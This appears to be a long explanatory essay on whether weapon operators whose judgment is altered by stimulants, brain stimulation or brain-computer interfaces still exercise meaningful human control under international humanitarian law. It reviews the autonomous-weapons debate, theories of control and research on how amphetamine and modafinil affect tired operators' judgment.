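# Whether the decisions of drugged, brain-stimulated or brain-interfaced operators count as meaningful human control

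## What is an augmented operator, and why is it unclear who decides?

An augmented operator is a person who controls or supervises a weapon while a drug, brain stimulation or a brain-computer interface alters their perception, alertness or speed. Armed forces have issued stimulants to aircrew for decades, and military laboratories are now testing electrical stimulation and interfaces that read brain signals. This matters to lawyers and philosophers because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, presupposes that people judge a situation before they attack, and because somebody has to answer when an attack goes wrong. In the debate about autonomous weapons, this concern is discussed as meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires people to keep enough control over the use of force for it to be lawful and for someone to answer for it. The worry in that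 debate is that nobody decides, whereas an augmented operator is plainly at the controls but may not be the one making the decision.

One example is the pilot of a single-seat fighter on a combat mission of more than eight hours. Under the U.S. Air Force manual *Flight and Operational Medicine Program (FOMP)* (2020, amended 2022), a flight that long may justify stimulants against fatigue, which aircrew call go pills. The wing commander authorises them after consulting a senior flight doctor. The pilot has already tried the drug on the ground and signed a consent form, and she may decline it. Some hours into the flight, she takes a tablet. Later, an armed figure appears on her screen. She considers what she sees and either releases a bomb or holds back.

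*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) describes a very different operator, a soldier with a neural implant who watches images from a remote ground vehicle armed with a machine gun. The images change every 200 to 500 milliseconds, and his task is to spot lawful targets. His brain responds 250 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, before he is aware of having seen it. A computer detects the response and the gun fires. Koecke calls this set-up Mode B and offers it as an illustration of what engineers might build. Nobody has shown that any army has one.

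The drug affects the pilot's thinking for hours, but she is aware of every step from seeing to firing. The soldier is not consciously involved in firing the shot, even though he may be entirely unimpaired.

### Drugs, stimulation and interfaces

Drugs are the only kind of augmentation with good evidence of routine military use. The Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025) lists the stimulant dextroamphetamine among the drugs that all the American services allow for aviators. The Air Force also allows modafinil, a stimulant that is not an amphetamine. The services allow sedatives, or "no-go pills", to help crews sleep between missions. Each service writes its own rules, but taking the drugs is voluntary in all of them. The American civil aviation regulator bars commercial pilots from using stimulants. The Congressional Research Service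 reports persistent demand for the drugs among military aviators but gives no figures for how many take them. The Air Force manual also covers the crews of remotely piloted aircraft, so an augmented operator may well be working from the ground.

Stimulation means passing a weak electric current through the skin to change the activity of nerve cells. One method, transcranial direct current stimulation, uses electrodes on the scalp and a current of no more than a few milliamperes. Another sends the current into the vagus nerve at the neck or ear and probably affects the brain through the brainstem. Militaries have tested both, but there is no public record of either being issued for combat. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eleven recent studies with military personnel or military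 tasks. Some of the studies showed gains in multitasking and visual search, but the review found no reliable effect on vigilance, which is what a tired drone crew most needs.

The Air Force Research Laboratory reports better results. McIntire (2026), in *Optimizing Cognitive Performance in the Operational Environment with Neuromodulation*, summarises a previously published study in which forty people stayed awake for 36 hours. Thirteen hours in, half received vagus nerve stimulation and half a sham treatment. The stimulation sustained performance and mood for up to fourteen hours. In a field study, trainee air traffic controllers used a handheld device that delivered four minutes of current before class and again at lunch. They reported feeling more energetic and less stressed, but the effect on mood faded after about five days, and McIntire had too few instructor ratings to say whether they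 performed better. Other work is slightly closer to operational use. Feltman and Kelley (2026), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation and Aviator Performance During Simulated Flight*, tested scalp stimulation in simulated flight, and Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, cite a report that Navy SEALs tried a stimulation headset at five sites. These studies provide little evidence about how stimulation affects a decision to fire.

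A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into an output, such as a moving cursor or a command to a drone. The sensors may sit on the scalp, where the signal is poor, or surgeons may implant them. Some interfaces also send signals back to the brain. In an active BCI, the user produces the signal on purpose. Koecke's other example, Mode A, uses an active BCI. The soldier scans the scene through the vehicle's camera, picks out a target and imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The gun fires only after he imagines the press.

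A reactive BCI acts on the brain's response to a stimulus. Koecke treats such responses as subconscious, which fits Mode B but is too narrow as a general definition. The definition in the BCI Wiki, a community reference site, requires only that the user modulate the response indirectly. One laboratory example, which Moreno and colleagues mention, is spelling with the P300, a change in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. The user attends to the letter they want, and the computer detects the response when that letter flashes. The response is automatic, but the user knows what they are doing. The soldier in Mode B therefore cannot stop the shot because the designer chose to let the gun fire on the first response, with no pause after it. The designer could instead have used the same signal to mark an image for a second look.

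Researchers have already studied something like that second use. In *Cyborg Soldiers*, Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) mention two programmes that recorded "target detection" signals from the scalp, one to speed up the analysis of imagery and the other to warn of threats. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded both. The interface that fires a weapon remains a proposal. The introduction to an August 2025 post by Anna M. Gielas on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross describes BCIs as "field-tested" by the United States and China, but the post identifies no such test, and its strongest examples are commercial implants such as Neuralink's. Lubell and Al-Khateeb call their scenarios largely hypothetical.

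Augmentations of any kind also differ in whether they respond to the operator's state. An open-loop device delivers what somebody fixed beforehand, regardless of that state. McIntire's four minutes of stimulation before class are open-loop, and so, loosely speaking, is a tablet. A closed-loop device measures the user's state and changes its own stimulation or prompts in response, without asking each time. A mild version, which Lubell and Al-Khateeb take from the technical literature, would detect the brain activity that precedes a lapse of attention in a combat pilot and sound an alert. They also imagine an implant that adjusts a soldier's hormone levels when the readings are undesirable. Moreno and colleagues explain how a stimulation headset could become closed-loop once engineers link it to an AI system that records neural activity and corrects the current. DARPA has sponsored work on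 a closed-loop implant to restore memory after brain injury, but closed-loop stimulation of a person at a weapon is still only an idea. If it came, the operator might not know from one minute to the next whether the device was acting on them, whereas a pilot who takes a tablet knows when she took it.

### The targeting rules

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains three rules that matter to anyone deciding on an attack. They also apply as customary law.

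Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians may not be attacked unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and then only while they do. Soldiers can often identify a fighter by his uniform, but in other cases they have to judge by what a person is doing. Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near an army platoon, killing a wolf that took one of his goats. He looks like an attacker, but a soldier who waits a moment and looks again has some chance of finding out why he fired.

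Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a mortar crew is firing from the courtyard of an apartment block. The crew is a lawful target, but a bomb big enough to destroy it might bring down the building, so whoever decides must weigh the harm to the families inside against the value of stopping one mortar. That value is much greater if the mortar is shelling a crowded field hospital. No formula gives the answer, and the law leaves a fairly broad margin of judgment.

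Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to get those judgments right. The attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, do what is feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm will be excessive. For example, a drone crew follows a truck to a walled compound and, with fuel for another hour, waits for a better view. If children then climb out of the back, the crew must call off the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and a crew under fire could not have waited so long.

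### How augmentation could remove control

All three rules need someone who can take in new facts and act on them. Capacity is the operator's ability to understand the situation, weigh reasons and restrain an impulse. Drugs are the obvious threat to it. A pilot on a stimulant might be wide awake but too sure that the man with the rifle is an attacker. The Congressional Research Service lists disinhibition and impaired cognition among the side effects of sedatives, and regulations ground aviators for a set period after a dose. The issue became public when American pilots who had taken stimulants known as "go pills" bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan in 2002. If a pilot's capacity fails, the decision may still be her own, though a bad one, and the commander and the doctor who gave her the drug may share the blame.

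An operator has authorship of a decision when it comes from the operator's own reasons and not from an outside influence that bypasses them. A clear-headed operator can still lose authorship. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine an AI system that analyses what a soldier's eyes take in and sends a warning straight to the brain. They liken it to a comrade shouting that there is an enemy to the left. The comparison seems to understate the problem a little, because a soldier hears a shout as somebody else's opinion and can distrust the person shouting, whereas a signal inside the head may pass for his own perception. Lubell and Al-Khateeb warn that he could confuse his thoughts with the machine's calculations and become a "conduit" for the AI's determination.

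A further question is whether the operator has the opportunity to refuse, meaning the time and means to notice a proposed action and stop it before it takes effect. Koecke's Mode B soldier lacks this opportunity. He may be rested and sober, and the response that fires the gun draws on his own training and knowledge of combat, so he is arguably still in some sense its author. He can also disconnect from the system whenever he likes, but disconnecting does not stop a shot that his brain has already set off. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, holds that users must have an unconditional ability to override the technology. Even where designers provide an override, users may have little time to use it. Lubell and Al-Khateeb think it unrealistic to expect soldiers to question the calculations of a system whose whole purpose is to speed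 up their reactions.

After a wrongful killing, a court would need to know what had gone wrong, and an interface makes that harder to establish. Gielas points out that investigators may be unable to tell whether the user intended the act, the device malfunctioned, or the software that decodes the signal was flawed. The legal idea of action is also a problem, because the standard account, as Steinert et al. (2018) note, treats actions as bodily movements, and a soldier who fires through a brain response has not moved.

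### Augmentation as a help to control

The augmented operator should be compared with somebody tired and stressed, because military life produces few people who are calm and well rested. In a 2018 survey, an estimated 64.3 per cent of American service members on active duty slept less than the recommended seven hours. Van der Groen and colleagues cite evidence that sleep loss slows thinking and harms moral decision-making, and that the stress of combat-like training impairs attention, memory and reasoning even in elite units. An operator needs these faculties to judge cases like the man with the rifle and the mortar in the courtyard. The U.S. Air Force manual states that go pills can improve alertness, vigilance and ultimately safety on long missions. That claim comes from the institution that issues the pills, and an alert pilot may still judge badly, but one who is falling asleep can hardly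 verify a target. Interfaces might also help. Gielas suggests that a passive BCI, which monitors brain activity but takes no commands, could detect mental overload in one soldier and hand the decision to a less stressed colleague.

The strength of this argument depends on what the realistic alternative was. The Air Force manual recommends better scheduling and extra crew over medication, and warns against using the pills to make up for manning shortages or poor planning. On some missions, then, the alternative to a pilot on a stimulant is a rested second pilot who could have been assigned but wasn't. The comparison is less favorable to the reactive trigger, because the alternative is the same soldier, with the same training and the same view of the scene, deciding consciously. Koecke argues that Mode B could at most equal that soldier. It would save a fraction of a second, but the soldier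 could not take a second look at the man with the rifle if he wanted one.

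## What does meaningful human control ask of the person?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the weapons-review clause of Additional Protocol I, began promoting it in 2013 in papers that called for a legal requirement of human control over individual attacks. The phrase interested governments that had shown little interest in an outright ban. Diplomats could understand it without technical training, and people who disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was could still agree that someone should control it. They postponed the question of how much control would be enough.

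### The wording in Geneva and Washington

Most of the argument since then has taken place in Geneva, among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Their group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has moved away from the word "meaningful". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that the group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's chair used the same phrase in the title of a background paper, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. For an augmented operator, the addition of "judgement" matters more than the loss of "meaningful", because she can have control by holding a switch but has to use her own mind to judge.

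On 4 September 2026 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts adopted, by consensus, a report on what an international instrument might contain. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (quoted by the lawyer Aurel Sari in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling Text* (2025), used "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Both versions mention the human only as someone who does not intervene, and neither defines intervention. Koecke's Mode B soldier, whose brain response fires the gun before he is aware of a target, might therefore count as a human being who intervenes or as another sensor.

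The report also affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep four sub-paragraphs of the July draft that explained how to put human judgement and control into practice. In the final week, the chair moved the paragraphs on the role of the human into informal talks. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text, and that the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

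In November 2026 the treaty's parties held a review conference and gave the experts two more years, with the new task of developing an instrument and recommending whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and a month before the conference 163 states had called for negotiations. There is no dedicated protocol yet, but existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

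The United States has its own rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The word "further" allows for a person who made a decision when she switched the weapon on. The directive does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate. It makes the people who design and field the weapon responsible for leaving room for judgment, which the operator is then supposed to supply.

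### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that control must meet to be meaningful. They apply both conditions to a broadly defined system, which can include the weapon, the people who use it and the organisation around them.

One condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The test is whether the outcome would change if those reasons changed. A landmine fails because it explodes under a soldier and a child alike, even if the person who laid it would have wanted to spare the child. A guided missile that an operator can divert may pass. Tracking doesn't require an operator to have a finger on the trigger at the last moment, and that wouldn't be enough anyway if she had no idea what she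 was firing at.

The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and what effects it is likely to have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for the outcome. The condition is meant to keep people from being made scapegoats. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a dangerous situation. She is legally at the wheel, but has neither the time nor the information to do anything about it.

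### One operator, rested, exhausted and on a stimulant

Neither condition refers to sleep or drugs, so an example helps to show how they apply to one person. In this example, a drone operator has followed a truck to a walled compound. She believes it carries fighters, and she is about to fire when children climb out of the back.

If she is rested, she meets both conditions. She sees the children and holds fire. She would have fired if only armed men had climbed out, so the outcome follows her reasons. She also knows what the missile would do to the compound and that she would have to answer for it.

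Now suppose that she has been awake for 24 hours. The missile still goes where she sends it, and no drug or device has altered her brain. On some nights like this she would notice the children, and on others she would stare at the screen and miss them. Tracking seems to come in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say whether noticing the children seven times in ten is enough for control, or whether she would need to notice them nine times. Tracing gives a clearer answer. It requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, and the commander who put her on a second shift may well qualify, since he knows what the missile can do and how long she has been awake. The strange result is that somebody can answer for the strike even though nobody fit to judge it was watching the screen.

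If the same operator takes a stimulant, and we assume for now that it does only what the doctor intended, she sees the children every time, so tracking has improved.

Suppose the drug also makes her more confident. Whether real stimulants do this is an empirical question, but the possibility alone raises a problem for the theory. This time no children appear, and a man carries something long and thin from the truck into the house. Rested, she would have used her remaining hour of fuel to find out what it was. On the drug, she takes it for a rocket launcher and fires. She has still responded to reasons, because she would have held fire if she had recognised the object as a length of pipe. But the drug changed how much evidence she wanted before acting. The tracking condition cannot settle whether that is a loss of control, because it requires the outcome to depend on people's reasons without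 specifying how cautious those people should be.

The system could be required to track the reasons of her rested self, but the commander's reasons count as well. If he prefers quick decisions, the drugged operator may follow his reasons more closely than she did when rested. The law helps with clear cases, such as a man who is obviously surrendering. It helps less with the man and the pipe, where the law allows a range of judgments and the drug has shifted hers within that range.

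Tracing also becomes harder, because somebody now has to understand the operator too. The doctor knows the drug but has never seen the compound on the operator's screen. The commander knows the mission but probably not much pharmacology. If her service follows the Air Force's rules, the operator has tried the tablet on the ground and has some idea of how it affects her, but she may not be able to tell whether tonight's certainty comes from what she sees on the screen or from the tablet. Each of them has part of the understanding that tracing requires of one person, and it is unclear whether the three parts together are enough.

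### Roles and predictions

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, start instead from the jobs the human has to do. One is to act as a fail-safe. Image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches in tests designed to fool it, a mistake a person would catch. Another is to be accountable, so that somebody answers for an unlawful strike. The third is to exercise moral agency, because, on the argument from human dignity, a machine should not decide to kill a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single level of control for every weapon. They would require a high level by default and allow less only where states agree that it is enough for a specific weapon and use. A system such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, seems a likelier candidate for an exception than one that targets people.

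The operator's condition affects these roles unevenly. An exhausted operator is a poor fail-safe, since she may miss the school bus too. She can still attract accountability, perhaps too well, because an investigator will find her name in the log long before anyone looks at the roster. As for moral agency, it is hard to believe that a human operator protects the dignity of the man in the compound if she barely looked at him. Amoroso and Tamburrini measure machines against properly trained and conscientious soldiers, which is a sensible benchmark for judging a machine but gives less guidance about a conscientious soldier in her twentieth hour awake.

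Another legal scholar, Jonathan Kwik, divides control into elements that a military lawyer could check before an attack. Awareness means knowing about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. Weaponeering means choosing a weapon and its settings to suit the task. Context control means limiting the conditions in which the weapon operates, such as the area and the time. For the mortar crew in the courtyard, this might mean finding out which flats are occupied, choosing a small bomb with a delayed fuse, and attacking only while the families are out. Together these elements let the user predict what the weapon will do.

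A pilot on a go pill can meet most of this easily, because the drug doesn't make her bomb less predictable. The pilot herself is less predictable. A commander could apply Kwik's elements to her by learning how she reacted to the drug in the ground trial, choosing the dose, and keeping her away from targets in crowded towns. This is an uncomfortable way to think about a person, but commanders do something similar whenever they decide who is fit to fly. Koecke has applied the same elements to weapons that fire through a brain interface.

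### Do the standards assume a normal mind?

The diplomatic texts are largely about machines and take a healthy, rested operator for granted. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), by a coalition of campaign groups, does at least consider the user's mind, calling users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control. But in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the September meetings, the chair explains that understanding is difficult to ensure, so an amendment would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". That change is reasonable for regulating products, but it means that a weapon could satisfy the clause even if its operator were too tired to understand it.

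The critic's argument is weaker against the philosophers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their conditions on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which was about people. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action when it comes from a process in her that is her own and that responds to reasons. They wanted to explain, among other things, why we do not blame somebody who acts under hypnosis or while another person manipulates her brain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the idea of responding to reasons to a whole system of people and machines. They treated the person mainly as a source of reasons for the system to follow and no longer examined her own responsiveness, though nothing in the theory prevents testing it again.

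People who design military systems come closest to covering the operator already. van Diggelen and colleagues hold that control is meaningful only when the human has enough time to decide and to become aware of the context. An operator who is too tired to take in what is on the screen fails that test, however good the machine is. Their definition also excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would rule out a closed-loop brain stimulator that adjusts itself to keep the operator alert, but allow a pill with the same effect. They were writing about human-machine teams, and there is no reason to think they intended this difference.

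Human weakness has been part of the debate since its early days. The roboticist Ronald Arkin treated it as a reason to hand decisions to machines, arguing that they might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they would not act out of fear, anger or frustration. Hepworth and colleagues list involuntary physiological changes and the depletion of cognitive resources among the pressures on people who work with military robots. But few people have used human weakness to argue for minimum conditions that the human should meet.

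### Does the phrase add anything to the law?

In the view of some lawyers and governments, an attack is lawful if it meets the existing targeting rules and unlawful if it breaks them, whatever the degree of human control. The September report is fairly easy to reconcile with this position, because it presents human control as something that compliance with the law requires. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also narrowed its scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone and dropped a reference to ethics. The ICRC, which wants a new treaty, proposed additional provisions in August so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law. One would have banned autonomous weapons designed or used to target people.

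The doubters have a point about augmented operators too, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to an exhausted crew as much as to a rested one. One can also argue, without any new phrase, that a commander who has a rested crew available and sends an exhausted one has failed to take a feasible precaution.

In practice, though, lawyers tend to examine a crew's condition only after something has gone wrong. Suppose the exhausted operator fires at the truck without properly looking, and it turns out to be carrying fighters. She has arguably broken the duty to verify, but no civilian has died and nobody is likely to open an inquiry. The next week she may fire just as carelessly at a truck full of children. A standard of human control could require her commander to deal with her exhaustion before either flight, because it would cover how he arranges the work as well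 as the resulting attack. It would do so only if it included the operator's condition, and the September report, as its supporters and critics describe it, has no such clause.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would drop the word "control" for a different reason. They think the word implies machines with little autonomy and a human who micromanages them, and that it therefore holds armed forces back as robots become more capable. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. In the Australian military doctrine they draw on, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and her work is to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Their model is mission command, with machines among the subordinates. The leader sets out the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, and then trusts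 her subordinates to work out how to do it.

Their criticism applies only to a narrow idea of control. van Diggelen and colleagues count decisions people make before a mission as a form of control, and a designer who never sees the battlefield can satisfy the tracking condition. Mission command also depends on trust, shared understanding and initiative, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet a number of its principles.

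For augmented operators, the proposal has one clear advantage over the Geneva wording, which does not require anyone to ask whether the operator is competent. In Australian doctrine, trust depends on competence at the task in hand. A commander who takes that seriously has to ask whether a pilot nine hours into a flight is still competent to choose a target, and how the tablet has affected that competence.

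Augmentation becomes a difficulty when the augmented person is in command. One way a commander can deal with the speed of machines is to write orders in advance, when she is rested. But a single operator may soon direct a group of armed drones through a long night and revise her instructions as the situation changes. If a stimulant makes her slightly overconfident when she decides how much risk to civilians the group may accept, her misjudgment will apply to every drone, whereas the same overconfidence while flying one aircraft might lead her to misjudge one target.

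## What do amphetamine and modafinil do to a tired operator's judgment?

Researchers have tested whether amphetamine and modafinil, the two stimulants that air forces use, make people more alert and slightly overconfident, mostly in subjects who had missed one or two nights of sleep. The results differ between the drugs and depend on what one means by judgment. The drone operator watching the walled compound needs alertness to notice the children when they climb out of the truck, and skill to keep the aircraft and its camera where she wants them. When a man appears carrying something long and thin, she has to decide whether to fire or wait, and she needs some idea of how likely she is to be wrong about him. A drug could help her notice the children without improving her decision about the man.

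Killgore, Kahn-Greene and colleagues (2009), in *Sustaining Executive Functions During Sleep Deprivation*, also noted that stimulants seemed to restore simple alertness in sleep-deprived people, but that it was unclear whether they restored planning and decision-making.

### How the drugs act

Dextroamphetamine increases the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells and affect wakefulness, motivation and the sense of reward. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) explains that it blocks the protein that clears dopamine away after use and makes nerve cells release more of it. According to the review *Fatigue in Aviation*, the drug peaks in the blood after an hour and a half and has a half-life of about ten hours, so much of a tablet taken at midnight is still in the blood the next morning. The usual dose is 10 milligrams, which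 a pilot can repeat every four hours. The same review reports that 65 per cent of the pilots deployed in Operation Desert Storm in 1991 used it.

How modafinil works is harder to explain. It also slows the clearing of dopamine, though it binds only weakly to the sites involved, and it changes the levels of several other signalling chemicals. It peaks in the blood two to four hours after absorption and has a half-life of nine to fourteen hours, according to *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025). Regulators approved it for sleep disorders such as narcolepsy, so healthy pilots take it off-label. French military doctors could already prescribe it to pilots and mechanics in the 1991 Gulf War. The Dutch air force later turned to modafinil because it considered dextroamphetamine too addictive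 and the margin between a useful dose and a harmful one too narrow.

Dopamine and noradrenaline also seem to help the brain judge how much effort a reward is worth. A drug that acts on them may therefore affect that judgment as well as keep somebody awake.

### Staying awake and flying straight

Tired pilots don't lose all their abilities at once. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* covers seven studies in which researchers kept pilots awake for 17 to 62 hours. Measurable decline began after about 18 to 21 hours, and working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, declined before flying performance did. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* reports that on single-pilot missions in the Gripen fighter, attention declined after only about seven hours, while higher reasoning held up. An operator in that state could still weigh the children's lives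 against the value of the target if she noticed the children.

Stimulants are good at preventing this kind of lapse. In *The Effects of Modafinil on Aviator Performance* (1999), Caldwell, Smythe and colleagues twice kept six helicopter pilots awake for 40 hours at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The pilots took three 200-milligram doses of modafinil, supplied free by the manufacturer, one time and placebo the other, and flew a Black Hawk simulator at intervals through the night and the following day. On modafinil they flew four of the six manoeuvres better than on placebo, at or near their rested standard. The drug helped most between about 3:30 and 11:30 a.m., when sleep loss coincided with the low point of the body clock. It also caused vertigo, nausea and dizziness, especially in the simulator. Caldwell and colleagues thought a lower dose might avoid some of these side effects,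 but suspected that dextroamphetamine worked better.

*This Month in Aerospace Medicine History* (2025) describes a 64-hour trial of dextroamphetamine (Dexedrine) that the laboratory ran after an earlier 40-hour test. Aviators took 10 milligrams of Dexedrine or a placebo at midnight, 4 a.m. and 8 a.m. on two successive days. Dexedrine maintained their performance in the flight simulator throughout. The benefit was greatest early on the first morning but was still present late on the second afternoon, after 58 hours awake. Even so, the researchers concluded that the drug was no replacement for proper rest.

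Stimulants tend to look more effective in simulators than in real cockpits, because a real cockpit keeps people more alert in the first place. *Modafinil as a replacement for dextroamphetamine for sustaining alertness* reports a trial in actual helicopters. Eighteen military pilots each went through two 40-hour periods without sleep and made 15 flights. In each period they took three doses, four hours apart, of 100 milligrams of modafinil, 5 milligrams of dextroamphetamine or a placebo, so every pilot tried two of the three. Both drugs preserved alertness and situation awareness better than the placebo, and pilots taking them also did better on the trial's measures of judgment and risk perception. These results are some of the best evidence in the drugs' favour, although flying a helicopter is very different from choosing targets.

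Most operators who take a go pill have been awake for less than 40 hours. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, by Yara Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues, tested the drugs after a median of 17 hours awake. According to PsyPost's *Modafinil and caffeine improve vigilance of individuals deprived of sleep, study finds*, the volunteers were 32 members of the Dutch air force, 21 of them pilots. On three separate days, they took 200 milligrams of modafinil, 300 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo. Both drugs countered the loss of vigilance, and modafinil's effect seemed to last longer. The benefit was clearer on a simple reaction test than on a harder task. The researchers warned against reading too much into either result, because neither test is comparable to a pilot's work in flight.

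### Risk and decisions

A pilot who holds her altitude and reacts promptly may still choose badly. In *Restoration of risk-propensity during sleep deprivation*, Killgore, Grugle and colleagues (2008) kept 54 healthy adults awake for 44 hours and then gave each of them 20 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 400 milligrams of modafinil, 600 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo. Two hours later the volunteers answered questionnaires about risk and played a computer game in which they inflated a balloon. Each pump earned them more, but if the balloon burst they lost what they had earned on it.

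People on the placebo became more cautious than they were when rested. Their risk-taking in the balloon game fell by 32 per cent, and their danger-seeking score on one of the questionnaires also fell. Dextroamphetamine brought risk-taking back to its rested level. On several measures it had a clearly larger effect than caffeine or the placebo, but its effect did not differ significantly from modafinil's.

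The drugs that restore somebody's normal appetite for risk may not restore the ability to tell a good risk from a bad one. Apart from that problem, restoring the appetite may be harmless. The exhausted players may have stopped pumping because they could no longer be bothered, and a crew that hangs back when it should act can also get people killed.

That suspicion comes from an experiment with the same drugs at the same doses, in which 54 people played a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards from several decks. Some decks offer large wins but lose money in the long run, while others offer smaller wins but make money, and rested people gradually learn to prefer the second kind. The volunteers did this when rested, but chose less well after 23 hours awake and again after 46. The drugs, given at 44 hours, made volunteers less sleepy and more vigilant, but their choices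 remained as poor as the placebo group's until they had slept.

If both results hold, an exhausted operator on dextroamphetamine may be as willing to gamble as a rested person but no better than other exhausted people at judging which gambles are worth taking. That would be a bad state in which to decide about the man with the long thin object. But only 13 or 14 people on average received each treatment, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The card game also depends on learning from repeated losses, whereas an operator may never find out what the man was carrying.

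Other findings point the opposite way. The helicopter pilots, who took much smaller doses, kept their judgment better than they did on placebo. The effect of sleep loss on risk-taking is also unsettled, since *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* cites evidence that sleepless people can take more risks, and that caffeine prevents the increase. Turner and colleagues found in 2003 that a single dose of modafinil made it easier for people who had slept to cancel an action they had already begun, and that they took longer over their decisions. Both effects would help an operator who has to call off an attack, if they also occur after a night without sleep.

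### How sure, and how often right

People are overconfident when they are right less often than they expect to be. Suppose an operator studies 100 blurred figures and is 80 per cent sure that each one is armed. If 80 of them are armed, her confidence is accurate, although she is still wrong 20 times. If only 65 are armed, she is overconfident by 15 percentage points and wrong 35 times.

A drug can create a gap between an operator's confidence and her accuracy even while it helps her recognise weapons. Suppose she takes a second look whenever she is less than 75 per cent sure. (The law sets no such figure.) When she is exhausted and undrugged, she is right 60 per cent of the time and feels about 60 per cent sure, so she looks again. On the drug she is right 65 per cent of the time but feels 80 per cent sure, so she fires without a second look.

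Those numbers are invented, but Baranski and Pigeau (1997), in *Self-monitoring cognitive performance during sleep-deprivation*, found a real gap of this kind. Their volunteers went 64 hours without sleep while making visual judgments and doing mental arithmetic, and the researchers tested how well they could assess their own performance. People on a placebo got much worse at the tasks but knew it. People on 20 milligrams of dextroamphetamine also assessed themselves accurately throughout. Those who took 300 milligrams of modafinil overestimated how well they were doing, most of all two to four hours after a dose, roughly when the drug peaks in the blood.

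This appears to be the experiment reported in *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work. I* (1995), which had 41 military subjects. If so, only about fourteen people took each drug. The result is still a problem for air forces that prefer modafinil, because the people who took dextroamphetamine, the drug with the worse reputation, kept a realistic view of their own performance.

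An operator on a stimulant might therefore mistake a length of pipe for a rocket launcher and fire for either of two reasons. Modafinil might make her overestimate the strength of her evidence. Dextroamphetamine might leave her sense of the evidence intact but make her readier to act on it. The research is too thin to establish that the drugs differ in this way, but the distinction matters in practice, because a colleague who asked how sure she was would get a misleading answer in the modafinil case and an accurate one in the other.

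Later work on modafinil gives partial support. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, sixteen people stayed up on two nights and drove a simulator two hours after taking either 300 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo. Modafinil helped them keep to their lane, but it helped less with speed control, reaction times and staying on the road. They also rated their driving more highly on modafinil, perhaps too highly on short trips. The helicopter pilots in the 1999 simulator trial likewise reported losing less confidence on modafinil than on placebo, but they were also flying better, so some of that confidence was justified.

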